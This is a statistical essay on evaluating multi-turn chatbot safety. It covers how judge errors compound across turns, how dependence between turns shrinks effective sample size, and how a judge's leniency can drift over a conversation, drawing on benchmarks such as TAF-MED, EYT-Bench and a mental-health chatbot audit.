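Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of acceptable replies, and one flag fails the conversation. If the errors are independent, a conversation of n turns with only acceptable replies passes with probability 0.99^n. That is 90% for 10 turns but only 37% for 100. For 95% of such 100-turn conversations to pass, the judge would have to wrongly flag only about 0.05% of acceptable replies, or one in 1,950.

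When real violations are rare, most failed conversations are clean. Suppose 0.1% of replies are violations, and the judge catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of acceptable replies. Of 10,000 conversations with 100 turns each, about 952 contain a violation and 9,048 don't. The judge fails 918 of the first group and 5,736 of the second, so only about 14% of the failed conversations contain a violation. In 57 of the 918, the judge missed the violation and flagged an acceptable reply instead. If the judge flagged only one acceptable reply in 1,950, the share of failed conversations that contain a violation would rise to 66%. A team can use the judge's error rates to correct the overall count, but not to identify which failed conversations are clean.

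The proportions are very different in a stress test, where violations are common. For *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 three-turn scenarios in which a user with a serious illness announces a plan to treat it without a doctor and asks for medication advice. They tested eight models on all of them and had GPT-4o label each reply as safe, leaky (some relevant information but no usable advice) or unsafe. A conversation fails if any reply is unsafe, and 71.6% of the 4,000 conversations failed. Counting leaky replies as failures too would raise this to 78.7%.

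Two physicians independently labelled 400 of the conversations and then settled their disagreements. The judge agreed with them on 94.3% of single replies and 93.5% of conversation verdicts. It failed 264 conversations and the physicians failed 282. Since their verdicts differed on 26 conversations, the judge must have missed 22 unsafe ones and wrongly failed 4. Over 98% of the conversations it failed were therefore unsafe by the physicians' standard. That figure wouldn't carry over to ordinary traffic, because it depends on about 70% of the conversations being unsafe and on the judge having only three turns per conversation in which to make a mistake.

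False alarms in ordinary chats can depend almost entirely on the alarm threshold. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) tested detectors on about 1,000 presumably harmless chats with 2 to 16 user messages. One detector had flagged all 120 chats in an earlier sample, using a threshold tuned on a different dataset. After it was retuned to catch 90% of the risky conversations in the paper's own benchmark, it flagged none of the 1,000 or so harmless chats. A second detector, also tuned to catch 90%, flagged 11.6% or 20.0% of them, depending on which version of the benchmark was used to set the threshold.

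Rules that take the lowest score have the same problem on a continuous scale, because a longer conversation gives noise more chances to produce an extreme value. In the example of a chatbot whose replies all deserve 0.7, with independent normal noise of standard deviation 0.2, the lowest score averages about 0.39 after 10 turns and about 0.20 after 100, so the chatbot seems to get worse although its replies are just as good. Lowering the pass mark helps only gradually. A mark of 0.2 still fails 46% of the 100-turn conversations, and a mark of 0.1 fails 13%.

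### When errors cluster in the same conversations

The 63% figure assumes that errors on different turns are independent. *TRACE* (2026), a paper on multi-turn safety, uses a bound that holds without this assumption. The probability of at least one unsafe reply can't exceed the sum of the per-turn probabilities, and the same is true of false flags. With a 1% false-positive rate per turn, the bound for 10 turns is 10%, close to the 9.6% under independence. For 100 turns, the bound is an uninformative 100%.

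At 100 turns, the judge could actually fail anywhere from 1% to 100% of clean conversations. The figure would be 1% if all its false flags fell in the same few conversations, each flagged from start to finish, and 100% if every conversation received exactly one. Suppose instead that the judge wrongly flags 10% of the replies in one out of every ten conversations and none in the rest. The false-flag rate per reply is still 1%, but the judge fails only about 10% of clean conversations.

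An older experiment gives some evidence of such clustering. In *LLM-AS-AN-INTERVIEWER*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had one language model question another, grade its answers, give feedback and ask follow-up questions. Their default interviewer, GPT-4o, was right about 90% of the time when the researchers checked its work by hand. They also measured how often an interviewer's feedback had been correct at every turn so far. If errors were independent, they expected this share to fall by about 9% by the second turn and 18% by the third, roughly matching a decline from 90% to 81% and then 73%. It fell by 1.6% and 4% instead.

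With accuracy starting at 90%, these drops mean that an interviewer that was right at turn 1 was also right at turn 2 about 98% of the time. Kim and colleagues conclude that errors correlate across turns, with early errors influencing later ones. This is plausible given the typical mistakes they list. The interviewer sometimes repeated the same feedback turn after turn, or insisted that only the reference solution was correct, and an interviewer that does this at turn 1 will probably do it again at turn 2.

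Errors may also cluster because some questions are harder to grade, not because one error causes the next. Or feedback may be easier to get right after the first turn, in which case the errors could be nearly independent. The hand check covered only 162 pieces of GPT-4o's feedback, so a drop of 1.6% may be only a few cases. The result is a good reason not to assume independence, but it comes from three turns of mostly mathematical and factual questions, so it can't be used to correct for errors over 100 turns of safety scoring.

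Real violations also cluster within conversations. In Jamil and Schmitt's data, 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third replies were unsafe. If these were independent, 87% of conversations would contain at least one unsafe reply, but only 71.6% did. Part of the difference comes from pooling safer and less safe models, but a gap also appears within single models. For GPT-5.4, independence would give 88%, and the observed figure was 74.2%.

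### What judging errors do to a survival curve

A survival curve shows the share of conversations that have not yet failed after each turn. Hu and colleagues count a dialogue as failed at the first turn with a safety score below 2. They estimate the curve with the Kaplan–Meier method, which multiplies the shares that survive each turn:

S(t) = (1 − d_1/n_1) × (1 − d_2/n_2) × … × (1 − d_t/n_t)

Here n_i is the number of dialogues still running without a failure just before turn i, and d_i is the number that fail at that turn. Dialogues that end without a failure leave the calculation at their last turn. Many of the test dialogues have fewer than 10 turns, so the last points on the curve are calculated from fewer dialogues than the first.

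The survival curve applies the single-failure rule at every turn, so false positives compound in it too. Let h be the true chance of a first failure at a turn, f the judge's false-positive rate and r its sensitivity. If errors are independent, the curve falls at each turn by a fraction r·h + f·(1 − h) instead of h. With h = 2%, true survival to turn 10 is 82%, but with f = 3% and r = 90%, measured survival is 62%. A false positive also removes the dialogue from the count, so a real failure later in that dialogue never enters the curve. A missed failure keeps the dialogue in the count, and if the judge flags a later reply, the failure appears at the wrong turn.

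In *SaFeR-Steer*, 71% of the trained model's dialogues survived to turn 10, compared with 4% of the untrained model's. If the judge wrongly scored 3.4% of good replies below 2, even a flawless model would have a survival rate of 71%, so the trained model could be considerably safer than its measured survival rate suggests. Judging errors would have to occur at a rate of about 27% per turn to explain the untrained model's 4%, so small errors can't account for the gap between the two models.

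The threshold of 2 also counts bare refusals as safety failures, since they score 0. Hu and colleagues repeated the calculation with other thresholds. With a threshold of 0, which counts only harmful replies as failures, survival was 80% for the trained model and 9% for the untrained one. With a threshold of 3, which counts any reply short of the top score as a failure, survival was 42% and 2%.

Clustered errors change the shape of the curve as well as its level. Suppose the chatbot is flawless, but the judge wrongly flags 30% of replies in one conversation out of ten and none in the others. At turn 1 the measured failure rate is 3%. The misjudged conversations soon drop out, so by turn 10 the rate among the remaining conversations is only about 0.1%. The curve drops early and then flattens, as if the chatbot failed either early or not at all.

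### Choosing between the two rules

The main argument for a single-failure rule is that good replies don't undo a harmful one. In Jamil and Schmitt's test, 495 of the 2,521 conversations with an unsafe second reply returned to a safe third reply, but the user already had the medication advice. *DailySafe* (2026), a benchmark of everyday conversations with images, likewise doesn't let a later correction cancel earlier unsafe guidance. It also requires the judge to assess each reply by what the chatbot could have known at that point, which works in the chatbot's favour.

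Human ratings also give the rule some support. *MT-Bench-101* compared GPT-4's ratings with those of five experts, who rated 100 dialogues as a whole. GPT-4 agreed with the experts in 87% of cases when each dialogue was given its lowest turn score, and in 75% when it was given the average. The experts agreed with one another in 80%. The turns in these dialogues were closely connected, so one failed reply could spoil the rest, and the experts rated how well the replies met the task. The result may not extend to long conversations that move between topics.

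An average works better when no single reply matters much and the aim is to compare systems. It uses every score, and in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* it closely tracked the score for the whole conversation. Using only the lowest score discards most of the information. *Soda-Eval* (2024) considers the minimum more representative of a dialogue's quality, since a dialogue with a critical error can hardly be good. But most of its dialogues scored 2 under that rule, so the minimum does little to distinguish them.

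Conversation length should affect the choice. In a 10-turn test with common violations, a single-failure rule produces few false alarms. In 100-turn conversations with rare violations, it needs a far more accurate judge or a second check of each flagged reply. If two independent checks each had a 1% false-positive rate and a reply failed only when both flagged it, only about 1% of clean 100-turn conversations would fail, although sensitivity would fall from 90% to 81%. Asking the same model twice won't achieve this if it makes the same mistake both times.

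Requiring two flagged replies before a conversation fails is less effective. With the same judge, it reduces wrongful failures in clean 100-turn conversations from 63% to 26%. But a conversation with exactly one violation would fail only 59% of the time, down from 96%. Most of those failures would happen only because the judge also flagged an acceptable reply.

Another option is to ask for one verdict on the whole conversation. *CompanionSafe* (2026), which tests AI companions, has a judge label each conversation as safe or unsafe and cite the turns that support an "unsafe" label. It generates 1,300 separate dialogues at each length of 1, 3, 5 and 7 turns. A judge that gives one verdict per conversation doesn't automatically make more false positives as the number of turns rises. It may still become less accurate on longer conversations, so anyone comparing results across lengths needs to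 check the verdicts against human labels at each length.

The two rules can also be combined. To select training dialogues, Hu and colleagues required every reply to reach a safety threshold but only the average to reach a helpfulness threshold. Better replies could therefore make up for an unhelpful one, but a single unsafe reply excluded the dialogue. For the later reinforcement learning stage, they rewarded the model with a weighted mix of the lowest and the average turn score, where each turn's score combined safety, usefulness and faithfulness. Removing that reward lowered the smaller model's safety pass rate from 55.5% to 51.1%.

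## Turn-level metrics in 202 real conversations: how dependence between turns shrinks the evidence

The 100-turn example assumed an autocorrelation of 0.5. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, measured how closely neighbouring turns resemble each other in 202 real conversations between five German-speaking users and four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Deepseek). The conversations contain 11,639 turns in total and range from 11 to 507 turns, with a median of about 36. Some are about cooking, travel or studying, and others became adversarial.

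Schessl looked for measurable features of a conversation that correlate with manipulative replies. A language model, Claude Opus 4.6, gave every turn three yes-or-no labels, including one for manipulation and one for redefining established terms. Software then computed 66 metrics per turn. One kind, called embedding velocity, represents the meaning of each turn as a list of numbers and measures how far that list moves from one turn to the next. Other metrics are running totals, or averages over the last 20 turns. Each test correlates one metric with one label across all turns. The correlation coefficient r runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.

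An ordinary significance test would treat the 11,639 turns as independent observations. The April 2026 version of the paper corrects for the dependence between turns with a simple formula and a resampling method.

### Effective sample size

If each value in a series resembles the one before it, the series contains less information than its length suggests. The effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. Schessl computes it as

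n_eff = n × (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

where n is the number of turns and ρ is the lag-1 autocorrelation, averaged over the conversations. The fraction is the inverse of the factor by which autocorrelation multiplies the variance of a long total. It assumes that the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each further turn of distance. With ρ = 0.5, three turns are worth one independent turn.

| Kind of metric | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Effective observations, out of 11,639 |
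| --- | --- | --- |
| Running totals | 0.928 | 435 |
| Averages over the last 20 turns | 0.910 | 549 |
| Vocabulary and sentence structure | 0.500 | 3,880 |
| Embedding velocity | 0.057 | 10,394 |

The first two values are high mainly because the software computes these metrics as 20-turn moving averages. Neighbouring averages share 19 of their 20 turns, so their autocorrelation would be about 0.95 even if the underlying scores were independent.

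Schessl gives an example with 200 turns, a metric with ρ = 0.8 and a correlation of r = 0.15 between the metric and the label. The usual test statistic is

t = r × √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

With n = 200, a correlation of 0.15 gives a t of 2.14 and a p-value of 0.034, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the metric and the label were unrelated. However, the effective sample size is only 200 × 0.2/1.8, or about 22. Using 22 instead of 200 lowers t to 0.68 and raises the p-value to 0.51, so there are far too few observations to distinguish the correlation from zero.

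### A correlation involves two series

Schessl's formula is correct for the average of one series, but a correlation involves two, and the formula ignores the autocorrelation of the labels. A correlation depends on the product of the metric's and the label's deviations from their means, summed over all turns. Suppose the two series are unrelated. If the label changes at random from turn to turn, the products also change sign at random, however slowly the metric moves, and they cancel like independent noise. If both series move slowly, a chance match at turn 30 tends to last until turn 31, so products of the same sign accumulate.

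The statistician Maurice Bartlett published a correction for this in 1935. Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019), in *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, review it along with later versions. It replaces ρ with the product of the two autocorrelations:

n_eff = n × (1 − ρ_x·ρ_y) / (1 + ρ_x·ρ_y)

If the label in the 200-turn example has no autocorrelation, the effective sample size is 200 and the p-value stays at 0.034. With a label autocorrelation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 86 and the p-value is 0.17. With 0.8, they are 44 and 0.33. The effective sample size would fall to Schessl's 22 only if the label almost never changed.

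In an example from brain imaging, Afyouni and colleagues correlated the activity of one brain region in one person with that of 114 regions in another person. Those signals are unrelated, so about 5% of the tests should be significant by chance. Without correction, 35% were significant. With the authors' own correction, which is related to Bartlett's but more general, 2.6% were. Although the first region's signal was strongly autocorrelated, its correlation with a region whose signal was barely autocorrelated needed almost no correction.

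This contradicts Schessl, who claimed that the correction would be just as necessary if random labels replaced the real ones. Schessl predicted that an uncorrected test would then produce about 70% false positives for the most autocorrelated metrics, but with independent random labels the rate would be about 5% for any metric. Schessl reports autocorrelation for the metrics but not for the labels, so readers can't apply Bartlett's formula to the real findings.

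Ignoring dependence can also make findings look less significant than they are, which Schessl rules out. If one series tends to alternate while the other persists, the product of their autocorrelations is negative and the effective sample size is larger than n.

Bartlett's formula still assumes a simple pattern of dependence and no true correlation between the two series, so it works better for testing whether a correlation is zero than for putting a confidence interval around a clearly nonzero correlation.

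### Resampling whole conversations

The second method, the block bootstrap, needs no formula for the dependence within a conversation. It works as follows for each pair of metric and label:

1. Draw 202 conversations at random from the 202, returning each one before the next draw. Some come up several times, and about 37% don't come up at all.
2. Pool all turns of the drawn conversations, keeping each turn's metric and label together.
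3. Compute the correlation across the pooled turns.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and count how many of the correlations are zero or below and how many are zero or above. The p-value is twice the smaller share.

If 30 of the 2,000 correlations are zero or below, for example, the p-value is 2 × 30/2,000 = 0.03.

Drawing single turns instead would break up the runs of similar turns and treat them as independent again. With whole conversations, a correlation driven by a few long chats varies a lot from draw to draw, depending on whether those chats come up, so it gets a high p-value.

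Resampling also captures differences between conversations, which the formulas miss. If a user is hostile throughout one conversation, its turns may all have high metric values, and many may be labeled manipulative. Schessl computes autocorrelation within each conversation, relative to that conversation's average, so the autocorrelation doesn't reflect these differences.

A finding first had to pass an ordinary test with a threshold meant to keep false findings to about 5% of those that passed. It counted as robust only if the p-values from the formula and the bootstrap were also both below 0.05.

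### How many findings survived

Of the 81 correlations that passed the ordinary test, 47 still passed after correcting for dependence between turns, and 34 (42%) did not. Those 34 may still be real, but the evidence for them is weaker than it looked.

A metric with high autocorrelation can still produce findings that survive. For the manipulation label, all three findings based on rolling averages survived, despite an average autocorrelation of 0.91. Two findings based on text compression failed, although their average autocorrelation was only 0.11. By the formula, a metric with 549 effective observations needs a correlation of about 0.084 to reach significance, while one with 10,394 needs only 0.019. A strong correlation can meet the higher threshold, while a weak one can fall below even the lower threshold or fail the bootstrap. These results suggest that the strength of the correlation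 matters at least as much as autocorrelation, which Schessl calls the decisive factor.

Schessl had set aside 50 conversations with 2,871 turns to test replication. Of the 44 findings that survived in the other 152 conversations, 25 (57%) were also significant in the same direction in these 50. Of the 30 that had passed only the ordinary test, 9 (30%) were. Chance alone would produce about 2.5%, so some of the rejected findings were probably real.

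The comparison is biased towards the surviving findings, because the replication test used the same cluster-robust correction that had selected them. A metric with a strong correlation and little autocorrelation tends to pass both tests. Many of the 66 metrics also measure similar things in the same texts, so the counts of 44 and 30 overstate the number of separate tests. The hold-out set had a smaller share of manipulative turns (9% compared with 29%), which makes every finding harder to replicate.

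### What smoothing does to a correlation

Schessl applied an exponentially weighted average to the strongest single metric, with a weight of 0.3 on each new turn. This raised the metric's correlation with the manipulation label from 0.08 to 0.16, but it also raised its autocorrelation from 0.057 to 0.70, so the effective sample size fell from 10,394 to 2,033.

The 95% confidence interval for the smoothed correlation is 0.118 to 0.202. Without the correction for dependence between turns, it would be 0.142 to 0.178, less than half as wide. Both intervals exclude zero. Smoothing doubled the correlation but didn't strengthen the evidence that it differs from zero, since the unsmoothed correlation is about 8 standard errors from zero and the smoothed one is about 7.

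Smoothing can strengthen a correlation when the label persists over several turns. If manipulation comes in runs, the metric at turns 28 and 29 carries information about turn 30, and averaging the three reduces the noise. Averaging in earlier turns would only dilute the information in the current one if manipulative turns came at random.

But if the labels are only moderately autocorrelated, the single-series formula overstates how much smoothing reduces the effective sample size. With a label autocorrelation of 0.5, Bartlett's formula would give about 5,600 effective observations after smoothing. The smoothed correlation would then be about 12 standard errors from zero instead of 7, so smoothing would have strengthened the evidence.

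A dashboard that shows an exponentially weighted average smooths scores in the same way. Even if the scores are independent, giving the old average a weight of 0.7 produces an autocorrelation of 0.7 between consecutive averages. The line moves slowly and can look like a trend when nothing has changed.

### Similar scores can reflect similar behaviour

Autocorrelation in the scores can come from the chatbot's behavior as well as from the judge, since a chatbot may really be manipulative for ten turns in a row. Whether this reduces the evidence depends on what the team wants to estimate.

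Suppose the true quality of the replies in a 100-turn conversation has a standard deviation of 0.3 and a lag-1 autocorrelation of 0.9, and the judge adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The measured scores then have a lag-1 autocorrelation of about 0.62, and the single-series formula gives 23 effective turns. But the average score still differs from the conversation's true average by only about 0.02, because the judge's errors are independent and tend to cancel. The smaller effective sample size matters only for estimating how the chatbot behaves in general, since 100 similar turns are a poor sample of its behaviour.

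For that purpose, even 23 is too high, and the correct figure is about 8. The judge's noise makes neighbouring scores look less alike than the replies are, and the correlation fades more slowly than the formula assumes. When the judge is noisy, the formula can therefore miss much of the dependence it is meant to correct for.

Schessl recommends analysing how a metric changes from turn to turn instead of its value at each turn, which lowered the autocorrelation of the strongest cumulative metric from 0.93 to 0.12. But when a metric is a running total, each change is the score for that turn, so differencing only recovers the scores that the software had added up.

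Differencing the per-turn scores removes a constant bias or a shared error, because both turns contain it, but it also combines the noise of two turns. If the noise is independent with a standard deviation of 0.2, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.28, and neighbouring differences have a correlation of −0.5. Differencing reduces the noise only if the noise's correlation between neighbouring turns is above 0.5. It also discards the level of the scores, so a chatbot that is equally manipulative at every turn would show no change.

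### Many conversations from few users

The bootstrap treats the 202 conversations as independent, but they all come from five users. Schessl doesn't report how many turns each user supplied, or whether the same users appear in both the hold-out set and the rest of the data. If they do, replication in the hold-out set doesn't show that a finding applies to other people.

*RAW* (Kireyev, 2026) shows how much repeat users can weaken the evidence. It used public chat logs to estimate whether people stop chatting after a chatbot refuses a request. In 29,936 conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo, a refusal seemed to make users 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue. This would have been statistically significant if the conversations had been independent, but they came from only 10,130 users. Grouping them by user made the standard error 6.55 times as large and widened the 95% interval to between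 −5.9 and 22.2 points. For this estimate, the data were only about as informative as 700 independent conversations. A second result, for GPT-4o-mini, also lost its significance.

Kireyev traces the increase to persistent users who kept retrying refused requests. Kireyev measured whether a user sent another message, not a score for each turn, so the factor of 6.55 can't be applied to Schessl's data. Still, the result shows that grouping turns by conversation may not be enough.

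Schessl couldn't solve this by resampling users, because there are too few of them. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, tested this kind of resampling on benchmark questions that come from a small number of sources. With maths problems from 10 templates, the 95% intervals contained the target only 85% of the time. With coding tasks, they contained it 82% of the time when the tasks came from four software repositories, 53% when they came from two, and never when they came from one. With only one source, every resample contains the same data, so the interval has no width. A team with a single conversation has the same problem if it resamples whole conversations.

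Qiu's alternative is to use earlier data to estimate how much sources differ, then widen the ordinary interval accordingly. For average scores on tests that used few sources, this raised coverage to between 93% and 98%. To do the same for chatbot conversations, a team would need data from many more users than Schessl had.

### Model-made labels and the survey of other papers

The labels may also contain errors that persist from turn to turn. Claude Opus 4.6 analysed each whole conversation, then labelled it in chunks of 30 turns. If it misread a conversation as manipulative, it could have mislabelled a long run of turns, and the labels would be autocorrelated even if the chatbot's behaviour wasn't. Repeated labelling with different chunk boundaries gave a kappa of 0.82 for manipulation, but this measures only the model's agreement with itself. A computational linguist reviewed a sample and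 found no systematic disagreement, although Schessl notes that this wasn't a full reliability study.

Schessl is the only author, and the conversations are private. Other researchers can run the published code on synthetic data but can't check the labels or repeat the original analysis. The hypotheses were registered before the hold-out test, but in an internal document that is available on request.

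Schessl's paper surveys about 30 papers from 2020 to 2025 that report turn-level statistics. Twenty-six of them did not correct for dependence between turns, two addressed it and two partially addressed it. *MT-Bench-101* and *Soda-Eval* are among the 26. The list also contains datasets, software and a literature survey, whose main conclusions may not depend on a significance test across pooled turns.

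The survey doesn't show how many published findings would fail. Schessl notes that the 42% rate may be higher or lower in other datasets, depending on the design of the metrics and the length of the conversations.

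## A judge that grows more lenient in later turns: EYT-Bench and an audit of mental-health chatbots

A judge's bias can change over the course of a conversation. If a judge scores replies slightly too high at turn 2 and much too high at turn 9, a chatbot whose replies are equally good throughout will seem to improve. In *Enjoy Your Talk*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found signs of this in the judge for their benchmark, EYT-Bench.

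EYT-Bench tests how well a chatbot sustains a personal conversation. A language model plays a user with a written background, a mood and a goal. The conversation ends after 10 turns, or earlier if the simulated user reports twice in a row that it has reached its goal. Gong and colleagues ran 200 conversations with each of 17 models, and the 3,400 conversations averaged about 7.8 turns. A judge scored every reply from 0 to 5 on empathy, fit with the user's personality, and how human it sounded. Gemini 3.1 Pro played both the user and the judge, although the design called for different model families. It was also one of the 17 models tested.

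### The judge and five human annotators

Five people rated 59 of the turns, from 10 conversations with nine of the models. The judge's empathy scores exceeded the annotators' average by 0.18 points in early turns and by 0.50 points in late turns. Elsewhere in the paper, "early" means the first two turns. That definition fits here too, because the 10 conversations would then supply 20 early turns and 39 late ones, which would give the paper's overall excess of 0.39 points.

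The rise of 0.32 points is therefore based on very little data, and Gong and colleagues give no confidence interval for it. If the gap between judge and annotators had a standard deviation of 0.6 from turn to turn, the standard error of the rise would be about 0.17, putting the rise just under two standard errors from zero. Even that standard error is correct only if the turns are independent, and they come from just 10 conversations.

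The mix of conversations could also explain a small part of the rise. The judge's excess was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 0.82 points. A 10-turn conversation supplies 10% of the early turns but 21% of the late ones. If the excess stayed at 0.82 points throughout that conversation and at 0.3 in all others, the late average would still be about 0.05 points higher than the early one.

The annotators could see the judge's scores while they rated, which probably pulled their ratings towards the judge's. If this influence moved every rating halfway to the judge's score, the gaps without it would have been 0.36 and 1.00, and the rise would be twice as large. But if the annotators relied less on the judge's scores later on, the gap would have grown without any change in the judge. The annotators may also have become stricter, for example because they tired of repeated expressions of sympathy.

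The usual agreement figures wouldn't reveal the problem. The judge's empathy scores correlated at 0.87 with the annotators' average and were within one point of it on 93.2% of turns. Both figures can be high even if the judge's bias grows by a third of a point.

Another judge might have a different pattern. When Gong and colleagues had DeepSeek-V4-Pro rescore 46 conversations, empathy scores fell by an average of 11.2 points on a 0–100 scale. The changes ranged from −61.0 to +31.0 across the 11 combinations of model and user set.

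### How the bias creates a false trend

Suppose every reply in a 10-turn conversation deserves the same score, but the judge scores turn 1 too high by 0.18 points and this error grows linearly to 0.50 by turn 10. The per-turn scores then rise by 0.32 points even though the replies have not improved. The running average rises by half as much, from 0.18 too high to 0.34 too high. If the chatbot's empathy instead fell steadily by 0.32 points over the same turns, its per-turn scores would stay flat.

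The table shows the results of fitting a straight line to such scores, assuming independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 per turn and a test at the usual 5% level. In the last row, the same rise of 0.32 is spread over 100 turns.

| Data | False rise | Standard error of the rise | Chance of a significant rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 conversation of 10 turns | 0.32 | 0.50 | 9% |
| 10 conversations of 10 turns | 0.32 | 0.16 | 53% |
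| 100 conversations of 10 turns | 0.32 | 0.05 | almost 100% |
| 1 conversation of 100 turns | 0.32 | 0.17 | 46% |

More turns average out the noise but leave the false rise unchanged, so the wrong conclusion looks better supported.

The bias can also affect comparisons between chatbots if their conversations differ in length. Suppose the judge's scores are 0.18 too high in each of the first two turns and 0.50 too high in each later one. The average is then 0.34 too high in a 4-turn conversation and 0.44 too high in a 10-turn one. Since conversations in EYT-Bench end early when the user reaches the goal, a chatbot that helps the user reach it quickly benefits less from the judge's leniency.

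Gong and colleagues also calculate a weighted average, because early turns may shape a user's impression more than later ones. In the main setting, the first two turns each have a weight of 0.10 and the remaining turns share 0.80. In a 10-turn conversation, every turn therefore has a weight of 0.10, so the weighted average equals the plain one. In shorter conversations, the first two turns count for less than in a plain average. At 8 turns, for example, they get 0.10 each and the others about 0.13, which shifts weight towards the turns where the judge seems most lenient.

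They repeated the calculation with early weights of 0.05 and 0.15 and report that no model changed rank, but their table shows a few swaps between nearly equal models, such as Gemma 4 31B and Claude Opus 4.7. Even stable ranks wouldn't rule out a bias that depends on turn position, because such a bias could raise all models' scores by similar amounts.

### How much of the "warm-up effect" is real

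For 16 of the 17 models, empathy scores were lower in the first two turns than in the later ones. Gong and colleagues call this the warm-up effect. The rise averages 9.2 points on a scale from 0 to 100, across these 16 models and the benchmark's two sets of user profiles. The judge's excess grew by 6.4 points on the same scale, from 3.6 to 10.0, so roughly 70% of the average rise could come from the judge.

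Subtracting 6.4 points from each of the 32 results would still leave a rise in 27 of them, but the average would be only 2.8 points. The human check is too small to show whether that average differs from zero. A real improvement is plausible, since a chatbot has more information about the user by turn 5 than at turn 1. Gong and colleagues treat the effect as real, conclude that the judge amplifies it, and advise against reporting scores based only on late turns.

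GPT-5.5 was the exception: its empathy scores fell by 12.6 points with one set of users and 8.5 with the other. If the judge became more lenient towards GPT-5.5 too, the real declines were about 19 and 15 points.

### Scoring each exchange on its own

A judge that reads the whole conversation so far has more text to read at each turn, and the earlier turns may influence how it scores the latest reply. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* avoids this by showing the judge only one user message and the reply to it. The researchers chose this design so that changes in the scores would reflect the chatbot's immediate behaviour rather than repeated scoring of a growing conversation.

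The audit covers nine chatbots and 30 simulated users. Each user combines one of five vulnerabilities, such as depression or psychosis, with one of six aims, such as seeking approval for a risky plan. A language model played these users with instructions to provoke unsafe replies. Each chatbot talked to each user three times, which produced 810 conversations of up to 10 turns. The judge gave 13 ratings of mental-health risk from 1 to 10, including one for concerning behaviour overall.

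To check the turn scores, 27 doctors gave 488 ratings of 375 exchanges without seeing the judge's scores. The correlation between a doctor's rating and the judge's was 0.49, compared with 0.41 between two doctors rating the same exchange. The judge therefore agreed with the doctors at least as well as they agreed with each other, but the doctors didn't agree closely. Of the ten who stated a specialty, six were general practitioners and none was a psychiatrist.

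For this check, the researchers subtracted each rater's own average before calculating the correlations, so the results show whether raters ranked exchanges similarly but not whether the judge is too lenient or too strict. The sample also included roughly equal numbers of exchanges from every level of the judge's scale, which tends to produce higher correlations than a sample of mostly safe replies would.

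Concerning behaviour increased over the turns, but the judge saw no history, so a growing prompt can't explain the increase. The simulated users may explain part of it, because they kept pushing for an unsafe reply and their later messages may have been harder to answer safely. When the researchers replaced the user message before a concerning reply with a calmer one, the chatbot's new reply was less concerning.

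### What an isolated exchange leaves out

Some harm can't be seen in a single exchange. Reassuring a user with obsessive-compulsive disorder once may be kind, but doing it an eighth time may reinforce the disorder. Advice to take ibuprofen at turn 9 may look fine unless the judge knows that the user mentioned a stomach ulcer at turn 2.

The researchers acknowledge that their turn scores don't capture how earlier context changes the meaning of an exchange. This is a serious limitation for the audit, because its main hypothesis is that replies which seem helpful in isolation become harmful over several turns. The researchers suggest scoring each turn together with the conversation before it, but leave this to future work because it would need many more long judge calls. The audit also has a score for each conversation, which Claude Opus 4.5 gave after reading it in full. The turn scores were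 added to locate risk within a conversation.

The average turn score had a correlation of 0.87 with the score for the whole conversation, so a straight-line relationship accounts for about 76% of the variation between conversations. Context could explain part of the remaining 24%, but so could noise and the choice of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to score the turns. Large differences between safe and unsafe chatbots can also produce a high correlation, even if scoring turns in isolation misses the harm in some conversations.

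Scoring each reply in isolation can also create a bias that depends on turn position. The judge has the whole conversation at turn 1, but at turn 10 it lacks the nine earlier exchanges. Suppose one in ten replies at turn 10 is harmful only because of something said earlier, and the judge rates the risk of each such reply 4 points too low. If its other scores are accurate, the average risk score is correct at turn 1 and 0.4 points too low at turn 10.

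One of the audit's experiments used both kinds of scoring. The researchers replaced a concerning reply with a safer one, let the conversation continue, and compared the result with the original conversation. When the judge scored the next reply after reading everything before it, it found less concerning behaviour in the safer version. Part of this difference could come from the judge having read the concerning reply in the original version. But the safer version still scored about 0.41 points lower over five turns when the judge scored the following exchanges in isolation, without having read the concerning reply.

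### The same claim as a statement and as someone's answer

Even in a single exchange, the judge can see that a claim comes from a speaker. Rabbani, Sahoo and colleagues (2026), in *DialDefer*, tested whether this affects judgments. They presented the same claim either as a statement, asking whether the statement was correct, or as a speaker's answer, asking whether the speaker was correct. In one example, a user asks what to do about someone publishing a friend's private details. GPT-4o-mini rejected the advice to "just block and ignore him" when it appeared as a statement, but accepted it when it came from "Speaker 2".

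Average accuracy can hide such shifts. Suppose a judge accepts 60% of correct claims and 20% of incorrect ones when they appear as statements, but 75% and 35% when a speaker makes them. If half the claims are correct, accuracy is 70% in both cases, even though the judge's acceptance rate rises by 15 percentage points for both kinds of claim. The paper's "deference score" adds the two increases, which gives 30 points here. A negative score means the judge accepts claims less often when a speaker makes them.

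Across five models and ten subject areas, the average size of this score was 15.9 points, while accuracy changed by less than 2 points. That score corresponds to an average shift of about 8 points in how often a judge agrees. The effect was two to five times as large for real Reddit conversations.

The direction depended on the subject. In an earlier version of the paper with four models, GPT-4o scored −53 on graduate-level science and +58 on the Reddit conversations, which were about personal conflicts. A judge could therefore become more lenient because a conversation has moved from a factual question to a personal problem, even if it scores every exchange in isolation.

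It is unclear how much of this carries over to judging chatbots. In one test with GPT-4o-mini, Rabbani and colleagues labelled the second speaker "LLM", and the deference score fell from 28.0 to 11.8. Most of their dialogues also had only two turns. Their results therefore show that conversational framing matters, but not that judges become more lenient as a conversation gets longer.

### How much of the conversation the judge should read

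A team can have the judge read each exchange alone, each exchange with everything before it, or the whole transcript once.

| Design | Exchanges read for a 100-turn conversation | Harm that depends on earlier turns | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Isolated turn | 100 | Missed | Lacks more context at each turn |
| Turn with history | 5,050 | Visible | Earlier turns can influence later scores |
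| Whole transcript | 100 | Visible | One score, so no trend over turns |

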